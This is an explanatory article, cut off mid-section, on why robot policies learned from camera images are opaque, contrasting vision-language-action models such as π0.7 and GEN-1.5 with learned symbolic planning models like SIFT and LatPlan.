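# Policies learned from camera images and the black-box problem in planning and robotics

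## What a policy learned from images is, and why it is called a black box

In robotics and automated planning, a policy is a rule that gives an action for each observation. The observation is the sensor data, usually camera images and joint angles, and the action is a command to the motors. Engineers used to write separate programs to find the objects in the picture, plan, and turn the plan into movement. A policy learned from images replaces these programs with a single neural network. The network is a long chain of multiplications, additions and simple cut-offs, and a training procedure sets its coefficients, called weights, from examples. People call such a policy a black box because nobody can tell from the weights and intermediate numbers why the robot moved as it did or when it will fail, even though anyone who has the network can print them all out.

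Much of the difficulty comes from the difference between the state, which is the set of facts that determine what happens next, and the observation, which is what the sensors record. In *End-to-End Training of Deep Visuomotor Policies* (Levine, Finn and colleagues, 2015), the robot's state consisted of between 14 and 32 numbers for the joint angles, the positions of the hand and the objects, and their velocities. The observation had around 200,000 numbers, nearly all of them pixels, but the network still had to infer from the image where the objects were. Sensors miss some facts entirely. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, 2019) gives the wear in a robot's motors and joints as an example.

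Two kinds of training produce these policies. In imitation learning, a person or another program demonstrates the task, and the network learns to reproduce the demonstrated actions. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, use the term only when the learner has just the recordings and cannot try things out or ask the expert again. The simplest version, behaviour cloning, treats the expert's action as the correct output for each recorded observation. In reinforcement learning, the robot acts without being shown the right action and receives a numerical reward, and the training procedure shifts the network's weights towards actions that bring more reward. *AI Planning* (2024) contrasts this with planning, which reasons over an explicit model of the world written in a formal language.

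Steering from pixels is an old idea. *ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1989) describes a network at Carnegie Mellon University that drove a converted Chevrolet van using a 30 by 32 pixel camera image and a coarse laser range image. The network had 1,217 inputs, a single hidden layer of 29 units and roughly 37,000 connections. Pomerleau trained it on 1,200 computer-drawn pictures of roads. After half an hour of training, it followed a 400-metre path through the woods in sunny weather about as well as the system that the university's vision groups had spent months tuning. Pomerleau's *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* reports that a later version learned in under five minutes by watching a human driver. In 2015, Levine and colleagues applied the approach to a robot arm. Their network of 92,000 weights turned images directly into motor torques, and the robot used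 it to screw a cap onto a bottle and place a coat hanger on a rack. Today's vision-language-action models, which also take an instruction in words, are far larger. Those that *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) examines have between 80 million and 7 billion weights.

### A delivery robot as a symbolic model

In *Target Languages (vs. Inductive Biases) for Learning to Act and Plan*, Geffner (2021) uses a toy problem called Delivery, in which a robot moves over a grid one cell at a time, picks up packages one by one and brings them to a target cell.

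A symbolic model describes this in named objects, relations and actions. The facts that hold at a given moment form a list of *atoms*, such as robot_at(1, 1), or at(a, 3, 1), which means that package a lies in column 3, row 1. Each action comes as a schema, written once with variables. With the names spelled out a little, Geffner's schema for picking up is:

```
pick(o, x, y)
   Preconditions:  at(o, x, y);  robot_at(x, y);  hand_empty
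   Effects:        add     holding(o)
                   delete  at(o, x, y);  hand_empty
```

The robot can pick up o at cell (x, y) only if o lies there, the robot stands there and its hand is empty. The next state is the current list of atoms, minus those the action deletes and plus those it adds. *Representation learning to act and plan* (Bonet and Geffner, 2026) defines the whole language, STRIPS, by these three sets of atoms for each action: preconditions, additions and deletions. Two more schemas, move and drop, complete the *domain*. An *instance* specifies which packages and cells exist, where everything starts, and which atoms must hold at the end.

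On a five-by-five grid, the robot is at (1, 1), package a is at (3, 1) and the target is at (5, 1). The robot cannot pick up the package now because, although two of the preconditions hold, the required atom robot_at(3, 1) is missing. The goal is a single atom in the instance, at(a, 5, 1). To find out what would happen if someone moved the package to (3, 4), we can change one atom and run the planner again. The shortest plan grows from six actions (two moves, pick, two moves, drop) to twelve.

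A policy can be as easy to read as a model. Geffner writes one for Delivery in four rules. The robot moves closer to the nearest package when its hand is empty, picks up the package when it reaches it, moves closer to the target while holding a package, and drops the package at the target. The rules refer to only four quantities: whether the robot holds something, the distance to the nearest package, the distance to the target, and the number of packages left. A learned policy is opaque because of its form and its input.

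### The same robot with only a picture

A network could also choose the robot's actions using only a picture from a camera above the grid. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels is 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. With one package, the picture can show at most 25 × 26 = 650 different situations, because the robot can be in any of 25 cells and the package can be in any cell or in the robot's hand. The network turns the 150,528 numbers into six scores, one for each direction of movement and one each for pick and drop, and the robot carries out the action with the highest score. To train the network by behaviour cloning, an engineer could use a planner to solve thousands of layouts and record a picture and an action at every step.

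Suppose the robot then tries to pick up a package from an empty cell. With the symbolic model, we can identify the failed precondition by name, but the network's output shows only that "pick" had the highest score.

The engineer also cannot look up the goal in the finished network, even though the goal determined the planner's actions and those actions determined the weights. If the target was at the right-hand edge of every training picture, "go to the marked cell" and "go to the right-hand edge" fit the examples equally well.

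An engineer can partly answer the question about the moved package by editing the picture, running the network again and seeing which action now scores highest. This test is easy to run, but it gives only one action for one picture. This network does not predict the next picture, so the engineer needs a simulator or the robot itself to find out where the robot would end up.

In one respect the comparison makes the symbolic model look better than it is, because someone has to tell the model which atoms are true, and a camera supplies only pixels. The model's answers are also only as good as its schemas, which engineers write by hand or learn from recorded sequences of actions, as in *Learning Lifted STRIPS Models from Action Traces Alone* (Gösgens, Jansen and Geffner, 2024).

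### Four kinds of generalisation

A policy generalises when it works in situations that training did not include. These situations can differ from training in at least four ways. The delivery robot might encounter a new appearance, such as evening light or packages of another colour. It might encounter a new placement, with a package in a cell where none lay during training. It might face more objects, say twelve packages after training with at most three. Or it might get a new task, such as clearing the target cell instead of filling it.

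Gao, Belkhale and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies*, sort such changes by what they alter. A change is visual if the initial images differ, semantic if the instruction differs, and behavioural if an expert would have to act differently. Evening light is only a visual change, while a moved package is both visual and behavioural. From these categories they derive 22 finer axes, among them camera position, object pose and new verbs in the instruction. The axes include clutter and distracting objects, which the robot must work around, but not an increase in the number of objects it must handle, probably because the taxonomy is limited to short tasks.

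Success at one kind of generalisation is weak evidence of success at another. Gao and colleagues ran 885 trials on a real arm and measured how the models' scores on different axes of generalisation were correlated. The average correlation was 0.84 between purely visual axes and 0.02 between axes from different categories. The set of models was small, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but a robot's ability to cope with new lighting is still little evidence that it can handle changes that aren't purely visual.

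Planning researchers define generalisation differently. *Learning to Search and Searching to Learn for Generalization in Planning* (2026) defines generalised planning as a setting in which one policy should solve every instance of a domain. Instances can differ in initial state, goals and number of objects, but they share the same relations and action schemas. The policy should therefore handle new placements, more objects, and any new task that can be stated as a new goal in the same vocabulary. Changes in appearance do not arise, because the instances contain no images. A task that needs a new kind of action, such as unlocking a door, is outside the domain until someone adds a schema for it.

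A schema applies to any number of objects because its letters o, x and y stand for any package and any cell. With one package on the five-by-five grid, it yields 25 concrete pick actions. With 100 packages on a 50-by-50 grid, the same few lines yield 250,000, and if the schema is correct, nothing has to be retrained.

A network is a fixed function from pictures to scores, with no explicit rule about packages in general. Training constrains its scores on the training pictures and possibly on similar ones. A picture with twelve packages is still 150,528 numbers, and the network still produces six scores for it. Whether the highest score belongs to the right action depends on how the function behaves beyond the training examples. The network's design can help. For example, a convolutional network applies the same small filter at every position in the image, which helps it handle objects in new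 places. Networks can also, in principle, learn policies that work for any number of objects. Geffner objects that even then it is not clear why these policies work, whereas for a representation in a formal language the answer follows from the semantics.

### Where the opacity comes from

The delivery network has no entry labelled "hand empty". Training adjusts the weights until the network produces the right actions, but it doesn't constrain what the numbers in between represent. In a small enough network, a person can sometimes work that out afterwards. Pomerleau drew the weights of individual ALVINN units as small images and recognised what the units responded to. Units trained on roads of one width were filters for whole roads, while a typical unit trained on roads of varying width picked out only the left edge. This worked for 29 units with one narrow job, but nobody can inspect seven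 billion weights the same way.

Policies are hard to read not only because they are large but also because their information is spread out. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) explains the problem for vision-language-action models. A policy represents far more quantities than a layer has units, so each unit mixes parts of many quantities and each quantity spreads over several units. This is called *superposition*, and it prevents us from interpreting units one at a time. For example, suppose two units carry three quantities a, b and c, with the first unit equal to a − b/2 − c/2 and the second to 0.87 × (b − c). A value of 0.5 on the first unit may mean that a is 0.5 and the others are zero, or that a and b are both 1 and c is zero. Telling these cases apart requires the second unit, which is 0 in the first case and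 0.87 in the second.

Ahmed and colleagues also looked for single units in a real policy that match facts a person can name, such as "the gripper holds the bowl", and still match them in held-out test runs. They found none. Methods for separating the mixed quantities exist, but *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) cautions against expecting them to reveal clean human concepts, since a robot can complete a task without having learned anything general about it.

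A learned policy also contains no explicit goal and no model of the world that a person could inspect. Levine and colleagues expressed the goal as a cost, for instance the distance between the object in the gripper and its target. The training procedure used that formula, but the finished policy does not contain it. In imitation learning, nobody may ever have written the goal down. A vision-language-action model does receive a goal in words, which is convenient for the operator, but the words are one more input and don't show how the network uses them. Some methods train a network to predict what happens next, but, as Geffner points out, the result is not a symbolic model that a person could query. Ahmed and colleagues show why this matters with the example of a gripper that closes short of a bowl. Either the policy misjudged where the bowl was or it started to close the gripper too early,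 and an observer can't tell which from the outside.

Even if every decision were clear, the loop between robot and world would add a difficulty, because each action changes the next picture. A slight error can take the robot somewhere the demonstrations never went, where its next error is likely to be larger. Pomerleau already noted that a network learning from a human driver must see how to recover from mistakes as well as how to drive accurately. Simchowitz and colleagues constructed problems in which the expert acts smoothly and predictably and disturbances die out by themselves. They proved that any smooth, deterministic imitator still makes errors in execution that exceed its error on the demonstrations by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task. As an illustration, an error that grows by 10% at each step is nearly 14,000 times larger after 100 steps.

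That is a worst case, and it can be avoided. In the simulations of Simchowitz and colleagues, policies that commit to several actions at a time did better, as did diffusion policies, which draw their actions from a richer probability distribution. Sufficiently varied demonstrations also limit the growth in error. When actions are discrete, as on the delivery grid, the error grows at most polynomially, according to earlier theory. For a real arm, though, a small error on recorded data does not guarantee a small error in a run, so an engineer who wants to predict the robot's behavior has to study the network together with the robot's surroundings.

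It is also hard to write down what the policy must never do. "Never drop a package outside the target cell" takes one line in the symbolic model: drop(o, x, y) may occur only where target(x, y) holds. The network's input is an image, with no symbols for cells or packages, so the same rule would have to describe every picture in which the robot stands anywhere but on the target, in any light and from any camera angle. There is no obvious way to write that description, because nobody has fully modelled how the camera turns states into images. Levine and colleagues treat that process as unknown and define the cost over states. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues also express safety constraints as limits on states and actions, and add that operators often assume such constraints without specifying them.

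### Explaining, verifying and supervising

Explaining a decision means saying what caused it. Verifying a policy means proving that it meets a precise specification in every case the stated assumptions cover. Supervising it means watching it run and approving its actions, correcting them or taking over. Any of these can exist without the others. An engineer might prove that the delivery robot never leaves the grid and still not know why it turned left at (2, 3). A correct explanation of that turn doesn't ensure that the next one will be right. A person with a stop button can supervise the robot without a proof or an explanation of its weights, but must notice in time that something is about to go wrong.

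Different people need different things from this list. In *IEEE P7001*, Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021) describe a transparency standard, drafted for the engineers' association IEEE, that sets out what each group needs. Users want to predict what the machine will do. They should be able to ask a care robot why it did something and, at a more demanding level, what it would do if they fell down, which is the same kind of question as the one about the moved package. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues also list system operators' wish for explainable policies among nine obstacles to using reinforcement learning outside the laboratory. Bystanders need to know only that the thing is a machine and what data it records about them. Safety certifiers need evidence of verification, a word that Winfield and colleagues use more loosely, to include testing. For learning systems, the stricter levels also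 require information about where the training data came from. The engineers who build the robot appear in the standard mainly as the people who must supply all this, but they also need explanations to know what to repair.

To help investigators reconstruct the causes of accidents, Winfield and colleagues want autonomous systems to carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder, ideally with details of the internal decision process before the accident. The IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* reports that driverless cars had only simple event recorders, whose data showed what went wrong but not why. For a policy learned from images, a fuller recorder could store every image and every activation (the numbers each layer computes), but investigators would still have to work out what those numbers represented.

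## The view that policies should be learned end to end and judged by what they do

Some researchers accept that nobody can interpret a policy learned from images, but they see no reason to build robots any other way. They would train one network to turn sensor data into movements, give it as much varied experience as possible, and judge it by whether the robot does the job.

This view reflects a general argument about AI that Sutton (2019) makes in *The Bitter Lesson*. Sutton found the same pattern across seventy years of research. Researchers built their own understanding of a problem into their programs, the programs improved for a while, and then a general method using far more computation overtook them. The program that beat the chess champion Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. Twenty years later,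 search and learning from self-play succeeded in Go. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Sutton argues that computation keeps getting cheaper and the world is endlessly complex, so programmers should build in only the methods for discovering that complexity. Sutton would leave out notions such as space and objects, which are the vocabulary of a symbolic model.

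The history applies only partly to robots. The chess and Go programs searched using exact rules that programmers had written, so they had a perfect model of the game. Sutton also names search and learning as the two methods that scale, and planners use search. The essay is therefore an argument against hand-written knowledge but not against robots that plan with a learned model. Sutton also judges success by performance alone and does not address whether anyone could predict when the winning program would fail.

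Hand-chosen symbols also leave things out. In the Delivery model, at(a, 3, 1) gives the package's cell but not whether the package is soft or where a gripper could hold it. An engineer could add relations for both, but would have to know beforehand which properties matter. A network that works from pixels can use details that nobody thought to name. Some properties are also hard to describe. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, April 2026), a paper from the US company Physical Intelligence, gives the example of how a neatly folded T-shirt looks. Sergey Levine, who trained the bottle-capping robot arm of 2015, is a co-author. Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, from August 2026, similarly notes that it is far easier to show someone how to press two Lego bricks together than to describe it.

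Defenders of this view can also point out that we trust people without examining how their brains produce decisions. For example, an examiner licenses a driver after watching them drive.

The comparison with human drivers helps less than it seems, because we know from long experience how people fail, for instance when they are tired or drunk, and we can ask a driver what happened. The trials by Gao and colleagues suggest that a learned policy's success in one respect is weaker evidence of how it will perform in others than it would be for a human driver.

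### From camera images to movement

π0.7 has about 5 billion weights. Some 4 billion belong to its backbone, a vision-language model that Google had already trained on images and text, and 860 million to a smaller network called the action expert. Ai and colleagues describe how the two produce a movement:

1. Up to four cameras deliver pictures: one in front, one on each wrist and sometimes one behind. The model also receives up to six earlier frames from each camera, one second apart. A vision encoder turns the pictures into *tokens*, which are lists of numbers that the rest of the network can process.
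2. The joint positions and the words of the prompt become tokens too.
3. The backbone processes the tokens together. In each layer, tokens take in information from one another, so the numbers for the word "peeler" can come to depend on the part of the picture where the peeler lies.
4. The action expert takes the backbone's activations and produces a *chunk* of 50 future commands for the joints or the hand. On a robot that takes 50 commands a second, this covers one second.
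5. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 commands, and the model replaces the rest with a new chunk based on new pictures.

The action expert starts each chunk as random numbers and corrects them in five steps, using a technique called *flow matching*. During training, the procedure mixes a recorded chunk a with random noise ε in a proportion τ between 0 and 1, and the network learns to predict the direction from the noise to the recording:

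```
Input:    (1 − τ) ε + τ a
Target:   a − ε
```

Suppose one command in the chunk should be 10 and its random starting value is −2. The direction is 12, and five steps of 2.4 each lead from −2 to 10.

Flow matching is useful because people demonstrate the same task in different ways. If half of them reach around a cup on the left and half on the right, a network that gives a single best guess may average the two and steer the robot into the cup. With flow matching, some random starts lead left and others lead right. The diffusion policies that did well in the simulations of Simchowitz and colleagues work similarly. The random starts also mean that the same pictures can produce different movements on different runs.

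The training objective for the whole model is:

```
maximise over θ:   E_D [ log π_θ( a_{t:t+H} | o_{t−T:t}, C_t ) ]
```

Here θ stands for the weights, D for the recorded data, a for the actions from time t to t+H, o for the recent observations and C for the prompt. Training adjusts the weights to make the recorded actions as probable as possible, on average, given the prompt and the robot's recent observations. Flow matching does this approximately. The formula contains no goal, reward or rule about what the robot must avoid, so it favours whatever the robot did in the recorded data, including its mistakes.

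### Why the prompt contains more than an instruction

Physical Intelligence trained π0.7 on good demonstrations, clumsy ones, failed attempts and runs by earlier models. Without labels, the network would blend good and bad ways of doing a task, so the company labeled each robot recording with its length, its quality from 1 to 5, and any segments in which the robot made a mistake. When the robot works, the prompt specifies quality 5, no mistakes and a speed that only about the fastest 15% of recorded runs reached.

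Ai and colleagues tested the labels on a laundry-folding task. They sorted the demonstrations by quality and speed, then trained separate models on the best 30%, 50%, 80% and all of them, with and without labels. The model trained with labels kept improving as the data grew, even though the average demonstration got worse, while more data could make the model trained without labels worse. The claim that "general methods improve with data" therefore holds for this model only if people grade the data.

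The prompt also contains a subtask, such as opening the fridge door during a kitchen clean-up. A person or a second network can supply it. Since the words don't specify how to grasp the handle, the prompt can include *subgoal images*, which show what the cameras should see once the step has succeeded. These come from a separate image-generating network with 14 billion weights. Ai and colleagues call this network a world model. It generates new images when the subtask changes or after four seconds. The policy then has the easier problem of finding the movement that leads from the present picture to the desired one. Training leaves out parts of the prompt at random so that π0.7 can also work without them.

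### Tests on new instructions, appliances and robots

Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in the training data. In 14 scenarios with three to six instructions in a row, π0.7 followed clearly more of the instructions than its predecessors, π0.5 and π0.6. It also did better on indirect requests, such as picking up the object one would use to eat soup.

As with the delivery robot whose target was always at the right-hand edge, a model may learn to ignore the instruction if the robot always does the same thing in a given scene. Ai and colleagues tested for this problem too. In the training data, rubbish always went into the rubbish bin and dishes into the dish bin. When they asked for the reverse, π0.7 did much better than the older models, so the instruction does influence it. In some scenes, though, words alone are not enough. The subgoal images were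 critical for success when they asked the model to move food from the microwave to the fridge, because it had been trained only on the opposite direction.

For the shirt test, the company used a pair of heavy industrial UR5e arms, for which it had no laundry data. The folding demonstrations came from smaller, lighter arms. π0.7 folded a T-shirt successfully in 80% of attempts. Ten experienced operators, who had also never folded shirts with the UR5e, controlled the same arms remotely and succeeded in 80.6%. On a scale that gives credit for partial progress, the operators scored 90.9% and π0.7 scored 85.6%. The model also changed the demonstrated motion. People had tilted the smaller grippers to grasp the cloth, while π0.7 approached it vertically, which suits the larger arms.

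The operators made three attempts each, 30 in all, but the paper's text doesn't give the number of attempts behind the robot's success rate. The human success rate also doesn't seem to fit 30 attempts, since 24 successes would be 80.0% and 25 would be 83.3%. Even if the percentages are right, 30 attempts are too few to establish that people and the robot are equally good.

Ai and colleagues say success rates were often above 90% for tasks in the training data and 60 to 80% for new tasks or new pairings of task and robot. On familiar tasks such as making espresso, folding laundry and building boxes, the single model, π0.7, matched specialist models that the company had tuned for each task by reinforcement learning. This looks like Sutton's pattern, in which a general method catches up with special-purpose ones, although π0.7 had trained on runs by those specialists. A version trained without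 any runs by earlier models did significantly worse.

### New combinations or recall

Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026), the company's announcement of the model, describes the best-known test, in which a robot had to load a sweet potato into an air fryer. Given only that instruction, the robot made a few false starts and completed part of the task. It did much better when a person talked it through the steps. The company then trained a second network on these spoken instructions to take the person's place, so the robot could do the task without a human coach and nobody had to demonstrate the movements.

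Physical Intelligence searched its training data for the source of this ability. It found two episodes of a robot closing an air fryer and recordings of another type of arm in DROID, a public dataset. It considered all of them quite different from the test. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* disputes this because the arm in the DROID clip opens an air fryer's drawer and puts a bottle inside, which is close to loading a sweet potato.

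Ai and colleagues cannot cleanly separate new combinations of skills from recall. They kept the robot's own runs on the generalisation tests out of the training data, and for the appliance tests they chose tasks they had not deliberately collected data for. They concede that the data may still contain related skills under another label or within another task. They argue that compositional generalisation means remixing familiar skills, and that the practical benefit is the same either way.

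Judging a policy by what it does is enough for someone who wants a cooked sweet potato, but someone predicting whether the robot can handle the next appliance also needs to know whether its success depended on a close match in the training data. If it did, they would have to search the data for every new task, and Physical Intelligence needed a long search for one. A direct test would be to remove the air-fryer episodes, retrain the model and repeat the task. Ai and colleagues ran a broader test. When they removed the most varied 20% of the robot data, performance on short new tasks fell substantially, while removing a random 20% did much less harm. Variety in the data evidently helps, but the experiment can't show which episodes a particular success depends on.

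### From a single demonstration to a factory line

Generalist AI's GEN-1 could succeed more than 99% of the time on a task after further training on it. Its successor, GEN-1.5, needs far less preparation. It has a 30-second memory of video and other sensor data, and an operator can insert a 3- to 12-second demonstration into that memory. The model then attempts the task without any change to its weights. It succeeded 59% of the time on average across ten short tasks, including opening a jar and taking money out of a wallet. The average was 83% after ten gradient steps (small adjustments of the weights) on five minutes of data per task, or about 50 demonstrations.

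Generalist AI did not train the model for this ability and cannot pinpoint why it emerged. The company says skills learned from a single demonstration are more brittle than those learned through further training. It also found that ten training steps changed the weights by less than 0.15%, and suggests that such training rearranges existing knowledge rather than adding new skills. If so, the robot may be recalling movements from its earlier training. In one test, a robot that had learned to sweep a block into a bowl with a brush was given a dustpan instead, and it lifted the block with the dustpan and tipped it in. Generalist AI searched almost 1.9 million training scenes and found nothing close to this, but it searched by verbal description, which could miss a similar movement described in different words.

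Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5 on 10 November 2026. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, calls it the company's most capable vision-language-action model. In the most concrete result, a humanoid robot on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany took metal brackets from bulk bins and placed them in containers in the order the line needed. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), reports that the robot succeeded 96% of the time but that Google did not disclose the number of trials or the pace of the line. The head of Apptronik, which makes the robot, said that a few weeks of additional training had helped a lot and that performance dropped only slightly on the real line, according to 宋 (2026) in *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*.

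In more than 200 other tasks, success rates were 30 to 100% higher than an earlier baseline. These gains are a poor measure of reliability, because a rise from 5% to 10% and one from 45% to 90% are both increases of 100%. Still, a factory trial is a harder test than a laboratory demonstration, and progress has been quick. In July, The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* still described robots with the previous version as slow and clumsy at the most fiddly tasks.

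Companies that use such models improve them without finding out what went wrong inside. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes a routine in which engineers record demonstrations, train on them and try out the resulting policy on the robot. The mistakes it makes there tell them which demonstrations are still missing. If the robot fails on inside-out garments, the engineers record more demonstrations with inside-out garments. One customer had a working policy for smoothing the edges of machine parts after four days of this. The routine works well when failures are frequent, minor and visible. It protects less against a rare failure that does serious damage, because the engineers learn of it only when it happens.

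### How much the prompt reveals

Subtask text and subgoal images make π0.7 easier to follow than a network that turns images directly into motor commands. While the robot peels a cucumber, an operator can see the current step in words and a picture of how the scene should look a few seconds later. If the text is an instruction to pick up a peeler that the robot already holds, the fault lies in the network that chooses the steps. If the text and picture are both right and the gripper misses, the fault probably lies in the policy or the hardware. The operator can also change the text and see whether the robot's behavior changes.

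The subtask text and the subgoal image are inputs to π0.7. They show what the policy is told to do next, not why it moves as it does. The image comes from a separate network and is not a forecast of the robot's own movements. Since π0.7 can also act without a subtask or an image, a sensible subtask on the screen doesn't prove that the policy is using it. Asking for "no mistakes" in the prompt also doesn't prevent mistakes.

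In an example from Ahmed and colleagues, a gripper closes short of a bowl. If the subgoal image showed the gripper around the bowl, a wrong goal probably did not cause the failure. The engineer still would not know whether the policy got the position or the timing wrong, and the two faults may need different repairs.

Planning the steps in words doesn't remove the difficulty either. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system in which one model plans the task and talks to people, while another turns its instructions into movement. An operator can read the plan, but the planner is itself a large network, and why it chose one step over another is no easier to inspect.

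With GEN-1.5, there may be no text to inspect. The model has to infer the goal from the demonstration, and nobody can look up what it inferred. After training only to put one block into one bowl, it sometimes sorted several blocks by colour or category. Generalist AI regards this as physical common sense, and it might be welcome in a playroom. But in a factory that keeps its parts in a different order, staff would learn what goal the model had inferred only after it had rearranged the parts.

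## The view that the robot should learn a readable model and plan with it

Planning researchers want to avoid the black box by having the robot learn a symbolic model and plan with it. People used to write such models by hand. Geffner accepts that this does not scale, but attributes the problem to writing the models by hand rather than to the language they are written in. A learning program could search for a model in the same language. Because every sentence in that language has a fixed meaning, anyone could work out what the model implies for situations that never came up in training.

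One of Geffner's examples is the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with disks on pegs. The learning program received a graph of the positions in a three-disk puzzle and the moves between them, with no definition of a disk or a peg. It searched for the simplest set of schemas that generates exactly this graph. The schema it found is correct for any number of disks and pegs, largely because the program prefers simplicity, and one rule with variables is shorter than a list of what each disk can do.

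Neural network researchers hope to get similar generalisation from inductive biases, which are assumptions built into a network's design, such as that only a few objects interact at a time. Geffner objects that these are often just intuitions, and that researchers try a design, compare its score with others and try again without saying precisely what the network should learn.

In an August 2026 tutorial, Bonet and Geffner asked what an 80% success rate means when 100% is feasible. Their example is Minigrid, a simulated world in which an agent on a grid picks up boxes and opens doors. The rules are exact, so a correct policy never fails. A network that succeeds 80% of the time has learned something other than the rules, and its success rate doesn't show what it got right or wrong. Bonet and Geffner add that methods that aren't robust in such a simple setting won't be robust elsewhere.

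The question is less pressing for a real robot arm, because cloth slips and nobody knows whether 100% success is feasible. Even the experienced operators in Physical Intelligence's shirt test failed about one time in five. But when a robot puts packages in the wrong place one time in five, the messiness of the real world is a poor explanation, and a readable model would at least let an engineer look for a better one.

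### Learning a model from actions alone

Gösgens and colleagues, among them Geffner, showed that a program can learn a model without seeing any states. Their algorithm, SIFT, receives only sequences of actions and the objects each action involved. From these it has to discover the predicates (relations such as "holding") and the actions' preconditions and effects.

SIFT treats a predicate as the set of *action patterns* that change it. An action pattern is an action together with the positions of the relevant arguments. For example, "holding" describes one package, and picking up or dropping that package changes it, so its patterns are pick[1] and drop[1], where 1 stands for the first argument. There are finitely many such sets, so SIFT can test them one at a time.

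The test depends on one assumption, that an action never makes a fact true if it is true already, or false if it is false already. If two actions change the same fact and nothing changes it in between, one must switch it on and the other must switch it off. Take a short sequence from Delivery, with a for the package and c1 and c2 for two cells:

```
pick(a, c1)    move(c1, c2)    drop(a, c2)    pick(a, c2)
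```

Suppose the actions pick and drop both change some fact about a package, and the actions that change it for package a are pick, drop, pick, in that order. This sequence is consistent with pick making the fact true and drop making it false, so SIFT keeps the fact as a candidate. A person would recognise it as "holding", although SIFT cannot distinguish "holding" from "not holding".

Now suppose pick is the only action that changes some fact about packages. The relevant actions are then two picks in a row. They would need to have opposite effects, which is impossible for the same action, so SIFT rejects the candidate.

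A third candidate is wrong but passes because the sequence is short. Suppose pick and drop change a fact about the cell, which a person might call "occupied". For c2 the relevant actions are drop and then pick, so the candidate passes. But Delivery allows several packages in one cell. In this sequence the cell was always empty before a drop, so the learned model would make that a precondition of drop, and a planner using the model could not deliver a second package to the target. A longer sequence, in which the robot drops a and later b in the same cell with no pick there in between, eliminates the candidate, because the two drops would have to change the fact in opposite ways.

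Once SIFT has its predicates, it finds each action's preconditions by keeping whatever was true every time that action occurred. Gösgens and colleagues tested the learned models on larger problems, checking whether they allowed possible action sequences and ruled out impossible ones. Models learned from one random Delivery sequence passed 36% of these tests on average, compared with 68% for two sequences, 84% for three and 100% for four.

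With five sequences per domain, the models passed every test in 12 of 14 domains. The exceptions were Grid (0%) and Sokoban (4%). Sokoban is a puzzle in which an agent pushes boxes but can't pull them. An agent that acts at random soon pushes the boxes into corners, and the rest of the sequence contains little new information. Even sequences of 10,000 actions left an average of 126 candidate predicates, compared with three in a successful run. When Gösgens and colleagues added an action for pulling boxes, sequences of 300 actions were enough for 100%. SIFT also learned the original Sokoban perfectly when its input included which sequences passed through the same state. Gösgens and colleagues conclude that the difficulty lies in collecting informative data, not in learning from it. That is a fair assessment of the algorithm, but a real robot also has actions it can't undo, such as dropping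 a glass.

Gösgens and colleagues proved that for every domain, some finite set of sequences is enough to recover an equivalent model, provided the data can include information about shared states. It is harder to establish whether a particular set is enough, and they suspect this may be undecidable in general. An engineer therefore still has to test a learned model, as Gösgens and colleagues did.

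SIFT also needs more information about each action than a robot would normally have. In a sliding-tile puzzle, a record of the action "up" must also name the tile that moved, its column and so on. *Learning Lifted Action Models From Traces of Incomplete Actions and States* (2025) makes the same criticism. Bonet and Geffner describe several successors that trade one kind of input for another. SYNTH can do without many of the arguments, but needs symbolic states and the predicates. DIAS, a neural network with a similar purpose, works from symbolic states and the bare names of the actions. It learned eight of 13 domains correctly in all ten runs and four more in most runs.

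The language also limits what can be learned. Bonet and Geffner describe an agent made of two green cells, one above the other, that moves up, down, left and right. SYNTH can't learn how it moves because it can't single out the upper cell. Adding a predicate for "top green cell" solves the problem for this agent but not for agents of other shapes. A network that predicts pictures wouldn't need a predicate for either cell.

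### Learning a model from images

All of these methods assume that someone or something has already identified the object in the picture as package a, which is the hardest step for a robot with a camera. LatPlan, which Asai and Fukunaga introduced in 2018, starts from the pictures themselves. It uses an *autoencoder*, a pair of networks in which one compresses a picture into a short code and the other reconstructs the picture from that code. In LatPlan the code consists of bits, each serving as a fact that is either true or false. A second component learns which bits each action switches on or off. A planner can then search for a sequence of actions that leads from the code of the current picture to the code of the goal picture.

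Ten bits would be enough for the delivery robot with one package, since they allow 1,024 codes and there are only 650 situations. But if the codes were arbitrary, moving one cell to the right would flip different bits in different places, and no short list of effects could describe the move. So the code has to suit the actions as well as the pictures. Even a good code of this kind could not also represent a second package.

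A model can have the form of STRIPS and still be a black box. Xi, Gould and Thiébaux (2026), in *Learning Lifted Action Models from Unsupervised Visual Traces*, write that LatPlan's models are uninterpretable, don't transfer to a different number of objects or a different visual style, and need a picture of the goal. A person can see that action 12 switches on bit 7 but can't tell what bit 7 means. Asai later tried to learn schemas with variables from images, and *Learning First-Order Symbolic Planning Representations That Are Grounded* (2022) describes the resulting models as complex and opaque.

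Xi and colleagues avoid this problem by supplying the vocabulary. Their system, ROSAME-2, receives the predicates, the names and arguments of the actions, the list of objects, and the first and last states of each sequence in symbolic form. In between, it sees only pictures, and nobody tells it which actions took place. One network estimates the probability of each fact from a picture, another guesses the action, and a third component holds a probability for each possible precondition and effect. To predict whether a fact will hold after an action, the system calculates:

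```
next = now × (1 − delete) + (1 − now) × add
```

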